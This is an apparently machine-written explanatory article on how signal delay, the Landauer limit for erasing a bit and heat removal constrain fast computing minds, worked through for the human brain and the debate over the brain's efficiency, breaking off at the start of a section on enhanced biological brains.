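# Physical limits on fast computing minds: signal delay, heat and energy from the human brain to a star-sized computer

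## The three limits: signal delay, energy per operation and heat removal

Signals take time to travel between the parts of a brain or computer, each operation uses energy, and that energy becomes heat that has to be removed. These facts limit how fast a thinking system of a given size can run. They apply to nerve tissue, silicon chips, and the far larger machines that physicists and philosophers have imagined, such as a computer the size of a planet or one built around a star.

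Some of the limits come from the laws of physics and apply to every design. Others come from biology or current engineering. For example, nerve fibres carry signals far more slowly than light, and today's chips use far more energy per operation than physics requires. Better engineering can relax this second kind of limit, so the two kinds need separate treatment.

A mind's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a human brain doing the same thinking. At a speed-up of 1,000, one real second contains 1,000 subjective seconds, or nearly 17 minutes of thought. Delays grow by the same factor in subjective time, so a signal that takes a thousandth of a second to arrive takes one subjective second for such a mind.

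### Signal delay

Light covers about 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) in a vacuum. It moves at roughly two thirds of that speed in glass, so a signal in an optical fibre covers about 20 centimetres per nanosecond and takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel a kilometre. Even at the vacuum speed, a signal would take about 42 milliseconds to pass straight through the Earth. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, count the speed of light among the basic constraints on any computation, living or artificial, because no information can travel faster.

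These times are long enough to matter in fast electronics. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, whose clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres between two ticks, so a signal that has to go out and come back in that time can reach a point at most 8 centimetres away.

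Signal delay includes the time taken to switch transistors and charge wires, as well as travel time. A transistor, the electronic switch from which chips are built, takes around 100 picoseconds (a tenth of a nanosecond) to switch, and light would cover 3 centimetres in that time. An electrical wire also has to charge up before the far end registers a change. Ho and colleagues explain that this takes longer in thinner wires, because narrowing a wire raises its resistance by more than it lowers the charge it needs. Switching and charging therefore account for most of the delay inside a chip, while the speed of light accounts for most of it across a room or a continent.

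Delay slows a computation most when its steps are serial, meaning that each step cannot start until the previous one has finished. To add up 1,024 numbers, a machine with a single adding circuit needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 circuits, it can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A million circuits would still need ten rounds, because each round uses the results of the one before. Other procedures cannot be shortened this way. If the task is to square a number, keep its middle ten digits and repeat the procedure a thousand times, a second machine doesn't help, because it cannot start the next repetition until the first machine has finished the current one.

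The time for a chain of serial steps is simple to write down. If there are N steps, each needing a switching time s and a signal over a distance d at speed v, the total is

T = N × (s + d/v).

Adding hardware does not change N. It may increase T, because hardware takes up room and so tends to increase d. A chain of a million steps, each with a switching time of one nanosecond, takes 2 milliseconds if each signal crosses 30 centimetres at the speed of light. If the same machine is spread over 300 metres of fibre and every step has to cross it, the chain takes 1.5 seconds, about 750 times as long.

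Most real tasks mix serial and parallel work, and the serial part limits how much parallel hardware can speed them up (Amdahl's law). If 5 per cent of a job's running time is serial, even unlimited parallel hardware can make the job at most 20 times faster.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer concluded in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that computing produces some heat that even better machines could not avoid, and that this heat comes from discarding information.

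His argument starts from a simple memory, a particle in a landscape with two hollows and a hump between them. The particle stands for 0 when it is in the left hollow and 1 when it is in the right. Resetting the memory to 1 means getting the particle into the right hollow wherever it began. An operator who knew that the particle was on the left could push it over the hump and recover, on the way down, the energy used on the way up. If the operator knew it was already on the right, they could leave it alone. Neither action uses any net energy.

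A computer, however, applies the same push whatever the data are. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time, so without friction, a particle at rest in the right hollow can be traced back under a given push to only one starting point. The same push can therefore bring the particle there from both starting points only if the particle loses energy to its surroundings on the way.

The size of the loss follows from entropy, which measures the number of states a system could be in. Before the reset the memory has two possible states, and afterwards it has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. Total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2, and surroundings at temperature T do that by absorbing heat of at least kT ln 2. This quantity is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C:

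kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One watt, which is one joule per second, therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second at room temperature. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the same limit, which is the value of kT without the factor ln 2. At the precision of their estimates the slip makes no difference.)

The limit applies to every irreversible operation, meaning any operation whose input cannot be recovered from its output, as well as to deliberate deletion. An AND gate, a basic component of chips, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. For random inputs, a gate that keeps only its output discards about 1.19 bits on average, which sets a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An operation that discards nothing has no such minimum. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's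 Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge without losing information dissipated far less than kT ln 2. Reversible computing builds on this but is slower.

Cooling a computer reduces the minimum total energy it needs only if its surroundings are also cold. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin it is a hundred times smaller than at 300. But on a warm planet, even a perfect refrigerator has to do work to pump heat from 3 kelvin up to 300, and that work brings the heat released into the room back to kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin.

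### Testing the limit in the laboratory

Landauer's argument went untested for about five decades because nobody could measure such small amounts of heat, according to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). A group in Lyon first tested it in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumping rapidly between two spots held the bead in one of two positions, as in Landauer's picture. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the hump between the positions, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the chosen side, and turned the laser up again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and averaged it over a few hundred runs for each setting.

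Slower erasures released less heat. The fitted curve, extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, gave 0.72 kT, against a prediction of 0.693 kT. The agreement is good but not precise. The error bars on single points were 0.15 kT, a fifth of the effect, and the average covered only the runs in which the bead ended on the correct side. The limit applies only to the average. Some individual runs released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the bead the right way.

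More recent measurements are more precise. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used a microscopic cantilever, a tiny springboard that trembles by about a nanometre from heat alone. An electronic controller creates the two hollows by pulling the cantilever to one side or the other depending on its position. In data from their earlier work, the energy used per erasure approached 1.00 ± 0.02 times the Landauer limit as the erasure was made slower.

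They then changed the controller so that it switched slightly late, after the cantilever had passed the midpoint. Each late switch drew energy out of the cantilever and cooled it, and the erasure now took only 0.78 of the limit. The limit still holds, because the controller can only switch late if it has a record of which side the cantilever came from, and the total must include the energy needed to erase that record.

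All these figures cover only the energy of the bead or the cantilever and exclude the laser, camera and control electronics, which use vastly more. The experiments were also slow, taking several seconds per bit with the bead and about two with the cantilever, while an H100 completes more than a billion clock cycles per second. The experiments are good evidence that the minimum is real, but they don't show whether a useful machine could work anywhere near it.

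### Why a fast, reliable bit costs far more

The first reason is speed, because a faster push releases more heat. In the bead experiment, the average heat fitted the formula (0.693 + 8.15/τ) kT, where τ is the duration of the push in seconds. This gives about 0.9 kT for a 40-second push and about 2.3 kT for a 5-second push. *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) confirmed that extra heat of this kind remains even when the experimenters steer the memory along the best possible path.

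The extra energy needed for a faster erasure depends on the device. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, explain that for memories like the bead it depends on roughly the time a particle needs to wander from one position to the other, so a smaller memory can be faster for the same energy. They studied a cantilever that vibrates 1,090 times a second. In simulations, a simple erasure lasting ten vibrations, or about 9 milliseconds, took about 1.1 kT. When the erasure took less than about two vibrations, the cantilever warmed up because it had no time to shed its heat, and the simple procedure soon failed in more than one run out of ten. A procedure found by machine learning erased the memory in a single vibration with a quarter of the work and very few failures, so better engineering can avoid part of the extra energy.

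Reliability also takes energy. Thermal noise will soon flip a bit unless the energy barrier between its two states is high compared with kT. In the bead experiment, a barrier of 8 kT kept the bead in place for about 3,000 seconds on average, and one of 2.2 kT for only about 10 seconds. As a rough rule, the chance that thermal noise flips a bit during an operation is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in its state. Reducing that chance to one in 10²⁰ takes about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about 66 times the Landauer limit.

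Chips need such low error rates because they perform so many operations. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch at each clock tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, and an error rate of one in 10²⁰ would still mean a mistake every seven seconds. Making the switches another 100,000 times more reliable would stretch that to about eight days and need only 25 per cent more energy. Reliability therefore multiplies the minimum energy by tens or hundreds. Ho and colleagues similarly put the minimum for a reliable switch in a conventional chip between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Conventional chips lose most of that energy as heat at each switch, because they discharge their transistors abruptly.

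The design of a memory can add heat that slower operation doesn't remove. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon version of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in which a transistor lets charge on and off a small capacitor. Their device could count single electrons at room temperature. Even when they erased the bit very slowly, the heat stayed above the Landauer limit, and the efficiency fell further as they reduced the error rate. A DRAM cell has one energy minimum rather than two, so a stored 0 or 1 is a charge held away from its resting level. When erasure begins, the charge returns towards that level and its energy is lost as heat. The researchers expect the same to hold for much of modern electronics, which consists largely of transistors and capacitors, although they measured only this kind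 of cell.

Wires account for the largest part of the gap. To send a bit, a chip must charge a wire, which takes an energy of ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues note that this hardly changes as chips shrink. At 0.65 volts, charging one centimetre of wire takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 150 million times the Landauer limit. The following table compares energies from Ho and colleagues with that limit; the multiples are calculated from their figures.

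| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch, estimated minimum for conventional chips | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 to 350 |
| Switching a logic gate today | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Moving a bit off the chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) likewise puts the energy use of conventional computers at around 10⁸ times the minimum. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023 before reaching their limit, though this estimate is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Closing more of the gap would require a different kind of hardware.

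### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat, which can leave only through its surface. If a computer keeps its shape but becomes ten times larger in each dimension, its surface area grows a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold. If every litre still holds the same machinery, a thousand times the heat has to pass through a hundred times the area, so the heat flux, or heat leaving per unit of surface, rises tenfold.

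Consider a cube that produces 100 watts in every litre of its volume:

| Side of the cube | Total power | Surface | Heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 100 W | 0.06 m² | 0.17 W/cm² |
| 1 m | 100 kW | 6 m² | 1.7 W/cm² |
| 10 m | 100 MW | 600 m² | 17 W/cm² |

The inside is harder to cool than the surface. Where heat has to pass through solid material to escape, the temperature difference between centre and surface grows as the square of the size. Copper is one of the best conductors of heat, and a solid copper ball 10 centimetres across, heated at the same 100 watts per litre, would be only 0.1 degrees warmer at its centre than at its surface. At one metre across, the difference would be 10 degrees. At 10 metres it would exceed 1,000 degrees, enough to bring the centre close to copper's melting point.

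Large systems therefore pump a fluid through their interior. This helps a great deal, but the fluid must also cross the surface. A litre of water that warms by 10 degrees carries off about 42 kilojoules, so the one-metre cube needs 2.4 litres of water a second and the ten-metre cube needs 2,400. Ten times as much water must cross each square metre of the larger cube's surface as of the smaller one's. The channels also take up space and push the working parts further apart.

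Folding the surface into fins, as on a car radiator, does not escape the problem either. Earley points out that the heat from between the fins still has to pass through the smooth outline that encloses the whole object. If a given technology can carry only so much heat through each square metre of that outline, the total power can grow no faster than the outline's area, and for a computer that performs irreversible operations the rate of computing is bound by the same rule. Past a certain size only the equivalent of an outer shell can compute, and the rest must sit idle or serve as storage. (Quantum mechanics sets a separate ceiling on operations per second for each kilogram of matter, but it lies so far above any existing machine that heat stops a large computer much sooner.)

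Packing a computer's parts closer together shortens signal delays but raises the heat flux. Suppose a cube-shaped computer already runs at the highest heat flux its cooling can handle, and it must do the same thinking 100 times faster with the same energy per operation. Its power rises 100-fold, so its surface area must too, which makes each side ten times longer. A signal then takes ten times as long to cross, and to a mind running 100 times faster, the crossing seems 1,000 times as long. Better cooling or hardware that used less energy per operation would ease this trade-off, and a design that kept most signals local would be less affected by it.

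### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every system from the human brain to a computer around a star:

1. How long does a signal take to get from one side to the other, counting both travel and switching, and how long is that in the system's own subjective time?
2. How much power does the system draw? This is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy of each.
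3. What heat flux does that power produce at the surface, and what carries the heat away?
4. Which limit binds first as the system becomes larger or faster, and does that limit come from physics, from biology or from present engineering?

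## The human brain: 20 watts, slow wires and blood cooling

The adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. It runs on roughly 20 watts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the megawatt-hours used to train a large AI model. A neuron signals by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a thin fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at synapses, where each spike can release a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The brain's speed-up is 1 by definition, so its delays are the same in subjective and real time.

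### How long a signal takes

A spike travels far more slowly than a signal in a metal wire because the axon has to regenerate it all along the way. Channels in the membrane open and let in sodium ions, which raises the voltage inside the axon and opens the channels in the next stretch. In a bare axon one micrometre thick, a spike travels at 2.3 metres per second, according to Jan Karbowski's *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009). Speed grows with the square root of thickness. An average axon in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is 0.3 micrometres thick, so it carries spikes at about 1.3 metres per second.

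Many long axons have a fatty insulating coat, myelin, with a small gap about every millimetre. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), describes how the spike jumps from one gap to the next, which is faster than regenerating it at every point. A textbook rule of thumb is that spikes in these fibres travel at about 6 metres per second for each micrometre of thickness, although the rule comes from nerves outside the brain, where fibres tend to be thicker. The fastest fibres in the body carry spikes at about 100 metres per second. The table shows how long a spike takes at these speeds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the distance from the front of the brain to the back.

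| Signal path | Speed | Time to cross 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Bare axon, 0.3 micrometres | 1.3 m/s | 120 ms |
| Bare axon, 1 micrometre | 2.3 m/s | 65 ms |
| Myelinated axon, 1 micrometre | about 6 m/s | 25 ms |
| Fastest myelinated fibres in the body | about 100 m/s | 1.5 ms |
| Light in a vacuum | 300,000 km/s | 0.0000005 ms |

A myelinated axon one micrometre thick takes 50 million times as long as light to carry a signal the same distance. The brain's delays come from the way cells carry signals, not from the speed of light.

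Because its signals are slow, the brain has time for only a few steps in sequence. Merkle notes that a person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second and that a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, which allows at most 100 steps. If successive synapses are a millimetre apart on bare axons of average thickness, travel time lengthens each step to 1.8 milliseconds, and only about 55 fit. An H100 chip completes 183 million clock cycles in the same time. The brain can still recognise the image because enormous numbers of neurons work on each step at once.

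### Why the brain does not use thicker fibres

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up more space and use more energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its spikes only about 40 per cent faster, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. It also quadruples the axon's volume. Doubling the speed of an unmyelinated fibre would therefore take four times the width and 16 times the volume. In myelinated fibres, speed rises in proportion to width, so doubling the speed takes four times the volume.

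That volume pushes the neurons apart, so signals have to travel further. The magazine's example is the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep a larger brain equally well connected, and its axons thickened enough to keep the delay constant, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear.

Wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Karbowski uses a rule fitted to measurements across mammals: W = 0.166 × G^1.23, where W is the volume of white matter (mostly long, myelinated axons) and G is the volume of grey matter (cell bodies, synapses and short fibres), both in cubic centimetres. By this rule, a mouse, with 0.11 cubic centimetres of cortical grey matter, has a tenth as much white matter as grey, while a human, with 680 cubic centimetres, has about three quarters as much.

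Signals take longer to cross larger brains. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram. An elephant's is five million times heavier, and a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross it. That difference in mass implies that the elephant's brain is about 170 times as wide, so its fibres can be at most 1.7 times as fast as the bee's on average, which makes up for very little of the extra distance. Signals from brain to foot are also delayed, so an elephant relies less on reflexes and moves more slowly. It also has 97 per cent of its neurons in the cerebellum, the region that coordinates each step.

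A human brain is only about a third narrower than an elephant's, but its neurons are much smaller and closer together. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that among primates, most neurons stay small in species with larger brains, while among rodents they get larger. A rodent with a human's 86 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Thinner fibres would save still more space, but thermal noise limits how thin they can be. The channels in the membrane are single proteins, so small that random molecular motion can open them. One channel opening by accident can set off a spike in a thin axon, though it makes no difference in a thick one, which has many more channels. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres. Karbowski puts the limit at 100 nanometres, which is also the width of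 the thinnest axons known. On either figure, the thinnest fibres in the brain can hardly get any thinner. Stiffer channel proteins would be less noisy but would take more energy to open.

### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Much of this energy keeps neurons ready to fire. A resting neuron keeps its inside about 60 to 70 millivolts below its outside by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in, and the ions constantly leak back. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that maintaining this voltage takes 38 per cent of the brain's energy, with 28 per cent used in neurons and 10 per cent in glia, the cells that support them. Spikes take 13 per cent. Releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses, together with moving calcium, takes about 1 per cent. On a total of 20 watts,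 that is 7.6 watts for resting voltages, 2.6 for spikes and 0.2 for synaptic release. The remaining 9.6 watts go to general upkeep and everything else.

The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. Sandberg reports that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he thinks the true limit is probably lower. In a simpler calculation, the physicist Karlheinz Meier counts 100 billion neurons firing once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, which takes 10 watts, and 10¹⁵ synapses each receiving one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which takes another 10. On these figures, doubling the average firing rate would double the brain's power draw. Single neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but only briefly and only a few at a time. Sandberg estimates that the brain has enough energy for 1 per cent of its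 neurons to fire at any one moment.

Karbowski estimated the average firing rate of neurons from the glucose that the brain is known to burn, after calculating how much sodium enters a neuron with each spike and how much energy the pumps need to remove it. He got about 1.7 spikes a second for humans and 6.2 for mice. Neurons fire less often in larger brains. An average human neuron is also further from the neurons it connects to than a mouse's is.

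Karbowski attributes 80 per cent of the energy to spikes, 15 per cent to synapses and only 5 per cent to the leak at rest, which is quite different from Sandberg's breakdown. This is partly because Karbowski counts only the sodium pumps in the grey matter, which use about 5.5 watts, and leaves out the rest of the brain's upkeep. But the two also disagree about how much energy an idle neuron uses. In Karbowski's model, the sodium channels stay open long enough for each spike to let in about 3.4 times the minimum charge. If real axons close their channels sooner, spikes take a smaller share of the energy and the same glucose could support a higher firing rate. Both approaches allow an average of only a few spikes per second, but the split of energy between firing and resting is much less certain.

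### Merkle's estimate of the brain's operations

Merkle used the energy of a spike to estimate how much computing the brain can do. He started from the myelinated axon, which behaves like a chain of small capacitors that each spike discharges and the cell then recharges. A small gap in the myelin has about 30 square micrometres of membrane and a capacitance of 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The insulated stretch that follows is 500 times longer but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, so it adds twice as much again. The total for one millimetre is 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The voltage that drives the sodium ions is about 0.11 volts, counting both the electrical difference and the effect of their higher concentration outside. One jump therefore uses

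½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³ F) × (0.11 V)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

The same formula gives the energy needed to charge a wire on a chip. Charging a millimetre of chip wire to 0.65 volts takes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, eight times as much as the axon. The axon has more than four times the capacitance, but its voltage is six times lower, and the energy depends on the square of the voltage.

Merkle took 25 watts for the whole brain and rounded it down to 10 for the part that does useful computing. At 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per one-millimetre jump, 10 watts allows at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he used the image-recognition example to guess the average distance between synapses along a signal's path. A signal that travels 100 millimetres in a tenth of a second and passes 100 synapses meets one every millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation.

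The energy per jump is the stronger part of this argument because it rests on measured properties of membranes. Merkle chose small gaps and ignored other losses so that his result would be an upper bound, and he thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The step from jumps to synapses is much weaker because it treats the largest number of synapses that could fit into the time as typical. Merkle compared the result with estimates from two other methods. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 signals a second gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scaling up from the retina, whose circuits are better understood, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions a second, and each addition may take several synapses. His final range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

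### How the heat gets out

Twenty watts is not much heat for an object the size of the brain. Ignoring its folds, the brain has a surface area of about 600 square centimetres. If all the heat left through that surface, the heat flux would be 0.03 watts per square centimetre, a fifth of the flux from the 10-centimetre cube in the earlier example.

Most of the brain is too far from the surface to lose heat through it, so blood carries the heat out. Between 750 and 1,000 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute. At 20 watts, the brain produces 1,200 joules of heat in that time, and a millilitre of blood absorbs about 3.8 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the blood absorbed all of this heat, it would leave 0.3 to 0.4 degrees warmer than it entered. Sandberg calls this cooling "relatively tight" because the blood arrives at body temperature.

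Karbowski's model suggests a wider margin. He treated the brain as half a ball, with heat produced throughout, blood flowing through every part, and heat lost by conduction and radiation at the scalp. The model predicted that the deep brain would be 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the incoming blood and the scalp would be 34.7 °C, both in line with measurements. Near the surface, the brain is cooler than the blood, so the blood warms it. The scalp's influence fades over about 4 millimetres in a human brain, which is only the outer edge, and over about 2.5 millimetres in a mouse brain, which is more than half the radius.

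In this model, the blood warms the human brain on balance, because more heat escapes through the scalp than the brain makes. Karbowski's figures imply that about 11 watts escape this way, but the model counts only the 5.5 watts of heat from the sodium pumps. If it counted the brain's full 20 watts, the blood would have to carry away the remaining 9.

He also concluded that heat does not limit the size of brains. Unlike a solid copper ball, a brain has a separate blood supply for each cubic centimetre. The temperature deep inside therefore depends on the heat made in that cubic centimetre divided by the blood flowing through it, not on the brain's overall size. As far as heat is concerned, brains could be heavier than the largest known, which weigh about 5 kilograms, but birth and food limit their size.

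Heat sets a minimum thickness for axons, but noise sets a much higher one. Thinner axons have more membrane for their volume, so more sodium leaks in and the pumps that remove it produce more heat. In the model, halving the thickness doubles the temperature difference between brain and blood. Brain tissue is damaged above about 42 °C, which leaves a margin of 5 degrees. To use up that margin, axons would have to be as thin as 0.026 micrometres, which is a quarter of the thickness of the thinnest known axons and less than a tenth of the average.

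If neurons fired faster, sodium buildup would limit them before heat did. The pumps need seconds to clear the sodium that a spike lets in. In the model, a neuron with average fibres that kept firing at about 50 spikes a second would at times have as much sodium inside as outside, and it cannot produce spikes without a difference between the two. As that difference shrinks, pumping each ion also takes less work, so even with unchanged blood flow the deep brain never gets more than about 0.6 degrees warmer than the blood.

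These results come from a simplified model, and Karbowski allows for errors of up to 43 per cent in the estimated heat. His conclusion would hold even with much larger errors, because the ratio of pump activity to blood flow would have to rise at least tenfold to reach the thermal limit. A hot environment or a blocked blood supply would reduce this margin. In a healthy brain, delay and wiring volume limit growth, the energy supply limits the average firing rate, and noise limits how small the parts can be. These limits arise because the brain is made of cells, and none would apply in the same form to a different kind of machine.

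### How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit releases at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this limit to get a ceiling on its irreversible operations, but both his original essay and its paper version give the limit as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That figure equals kT multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of 2, so he probably used that logarithm by mistake instead of the natural one. The correct value lowers his ceiling from 1.6 × 10²² to 6.7 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 8.4 million a second per synapse if the brain has 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each.

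How close the brain comes to that ceiling depends almost entirely on what counts as an operation. Sandberg's essay gives two very different answers. The first uses a detailed simulation of a synapse that takes 1.2 million FLOP a second. Under the corrected limit, the real synapse has enough energy to erase only seven bits per FLOP, which would make it very efficient. The second uses Monteforte and Wolf's finding that a simple model network loses about one bit of information per spike. At that rate, the whole brain would lose only 10¹¹ bits a second, and erasing them would take at least 0.3 billionths of a watt.

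*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain's computing and communication use 1.26 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The last column of the table compares the energy available for each operation with this limit.

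| What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Power counted | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit lost per spike (Sandberg) | 10¹¹ | 20 W | 70 billion |
| One spike moving one millimetre (Merkle) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 W | 1.7 million |
| One calculation (*Scenarios and branch points*) | 10¹⁶ | 10 W | 340,000 |
| One bit of a high-precision FLOP (*High-performance neuromorphic computing*) | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3 W | 1.3 |

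The ratio in the bottom row deserves little weight because it depends on the assumption that each operation erases 128 bits, as if synapses worked with the precision of scientific software. The number of operations also comes from the researchers' own model of the brain.

### The dispute over wiring

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a more detailed case that the brain is efficient. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell thought the gap was closer to a factor of ten, which would leave conventional computers little room to improve on the brain. One reader responded with a post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.

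Cannell put the energy of a reliable bit at about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), some 50 times the Landauer limit. He treated a wire as a row of elements one nanometre long, each of which uses roughly this much energy to pass on a bit. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, carrying perhaps 10 bits a second, so at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre the wiring needs at least one watt. He assumed that synapses multiply signals with up to 8 bits of precision. Because they represent numbers by quantities of charge, he estimated that each multiplication needs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. On these estimates, a brain that uses about 10 watts for computing would be within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum.

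*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. The energy that holds a bit in place does not have to turn into heat when the bit is erased. A suitable device can recover most of it and release only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit was. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops.

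Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which discard the energy of each bit, and that the brain is a computer of this kind. Light can carry signals with little loss, but he considered optical parts too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip or a brain. He also considered superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He thereby conceded the main point about physics. His remaining claim is about engineering, and a new kind of device could overturn it.

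In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes also disputes the engineering claim that losses in today's chip wires are nearly as low as they will ever be, although he doubts that the question matters much for AI risk. Merkle's figures also count against a fixed minimum per nanometre. The spike in his estimate uses 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre, which is 20 times less than Cannell's value for a reliable wire and half his value for one that tolerates errors. Merkle's number is deliberately low, but a chip wire at 0.65 volts also uses less than half of Cannell's value for a reliable wire, and a lower voltage would reduce its energy further.

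Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed two physicists who assessed the brain's energy efficiency differently. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert reasons that the brain takes so much energy to run that evolution has presumably heavily optimised its energy use. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Both can be right, because evolution may have found an excellent design among those that cells can build, though every such design has to move vast numbers of ions to send a spike.

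### The dispute over cooling and size

Cannell also argued that cooling helps to explain why the brain is not smaller. He calculated that an uncooled brain would heat up to about 100 °C, and that one a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. The calculation treats the brain as an object in empty space that loses heat only by radiation, and it assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres, although the brain's outline has about 0.06. With the larger area, the same formula gives a temperature of about 4 °C for a 20-watt brain.

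Critics objected mainly that radiation plays almost no part in cooling brains or chips, and proposed a model based on conduction. Halving a brain's width halves the length of its wires and, if wiring uses most of the energy, halves its power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so twice as much heat has to cross each square centimetre, but it has only half as far to travel. In this model, shrinking the brain therefore does not make it hotter. Cannell answered that the radiation figures were only an illustration, that shorter wires do not reduce the energy used by synapses, and that a smaller surface lets in less coolant.

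The figures for blood flow support Cannell on this last point. If a brain were a tenth as wide and blood entered it at the same speed, the blood would have a hundredth of the area to flow through. With the power still at 20 watts, the blood would warm a hundred times as much, by about 35 degrees, which would kill the tissue. If all the power went into wiring and fell tenfold with the wiring's length, the blood would warm by about 3.5 degrees, still within Karbowski's margin. A real brain would fall between the two. An engineered machine could pump its coolant faster or start with a colder one, but a brain is limited to blood at 37 °C.

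## A larger or enhanced biological brain: birth, food and body heat

The usual explanations for why the human brain did not evolve beyond about 1.4 kilograms are that a baby with a larger head is harder to give birth to and that a larger brain needs more food. Modern surgery and farming have eased both problems, so a larger brain might now be an advantage even if it was not one in the past. Heat does not explain the limit, since Karbowski's model of blood cooling allows for brains heavier than any known.

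### Why evolution has not already made the change

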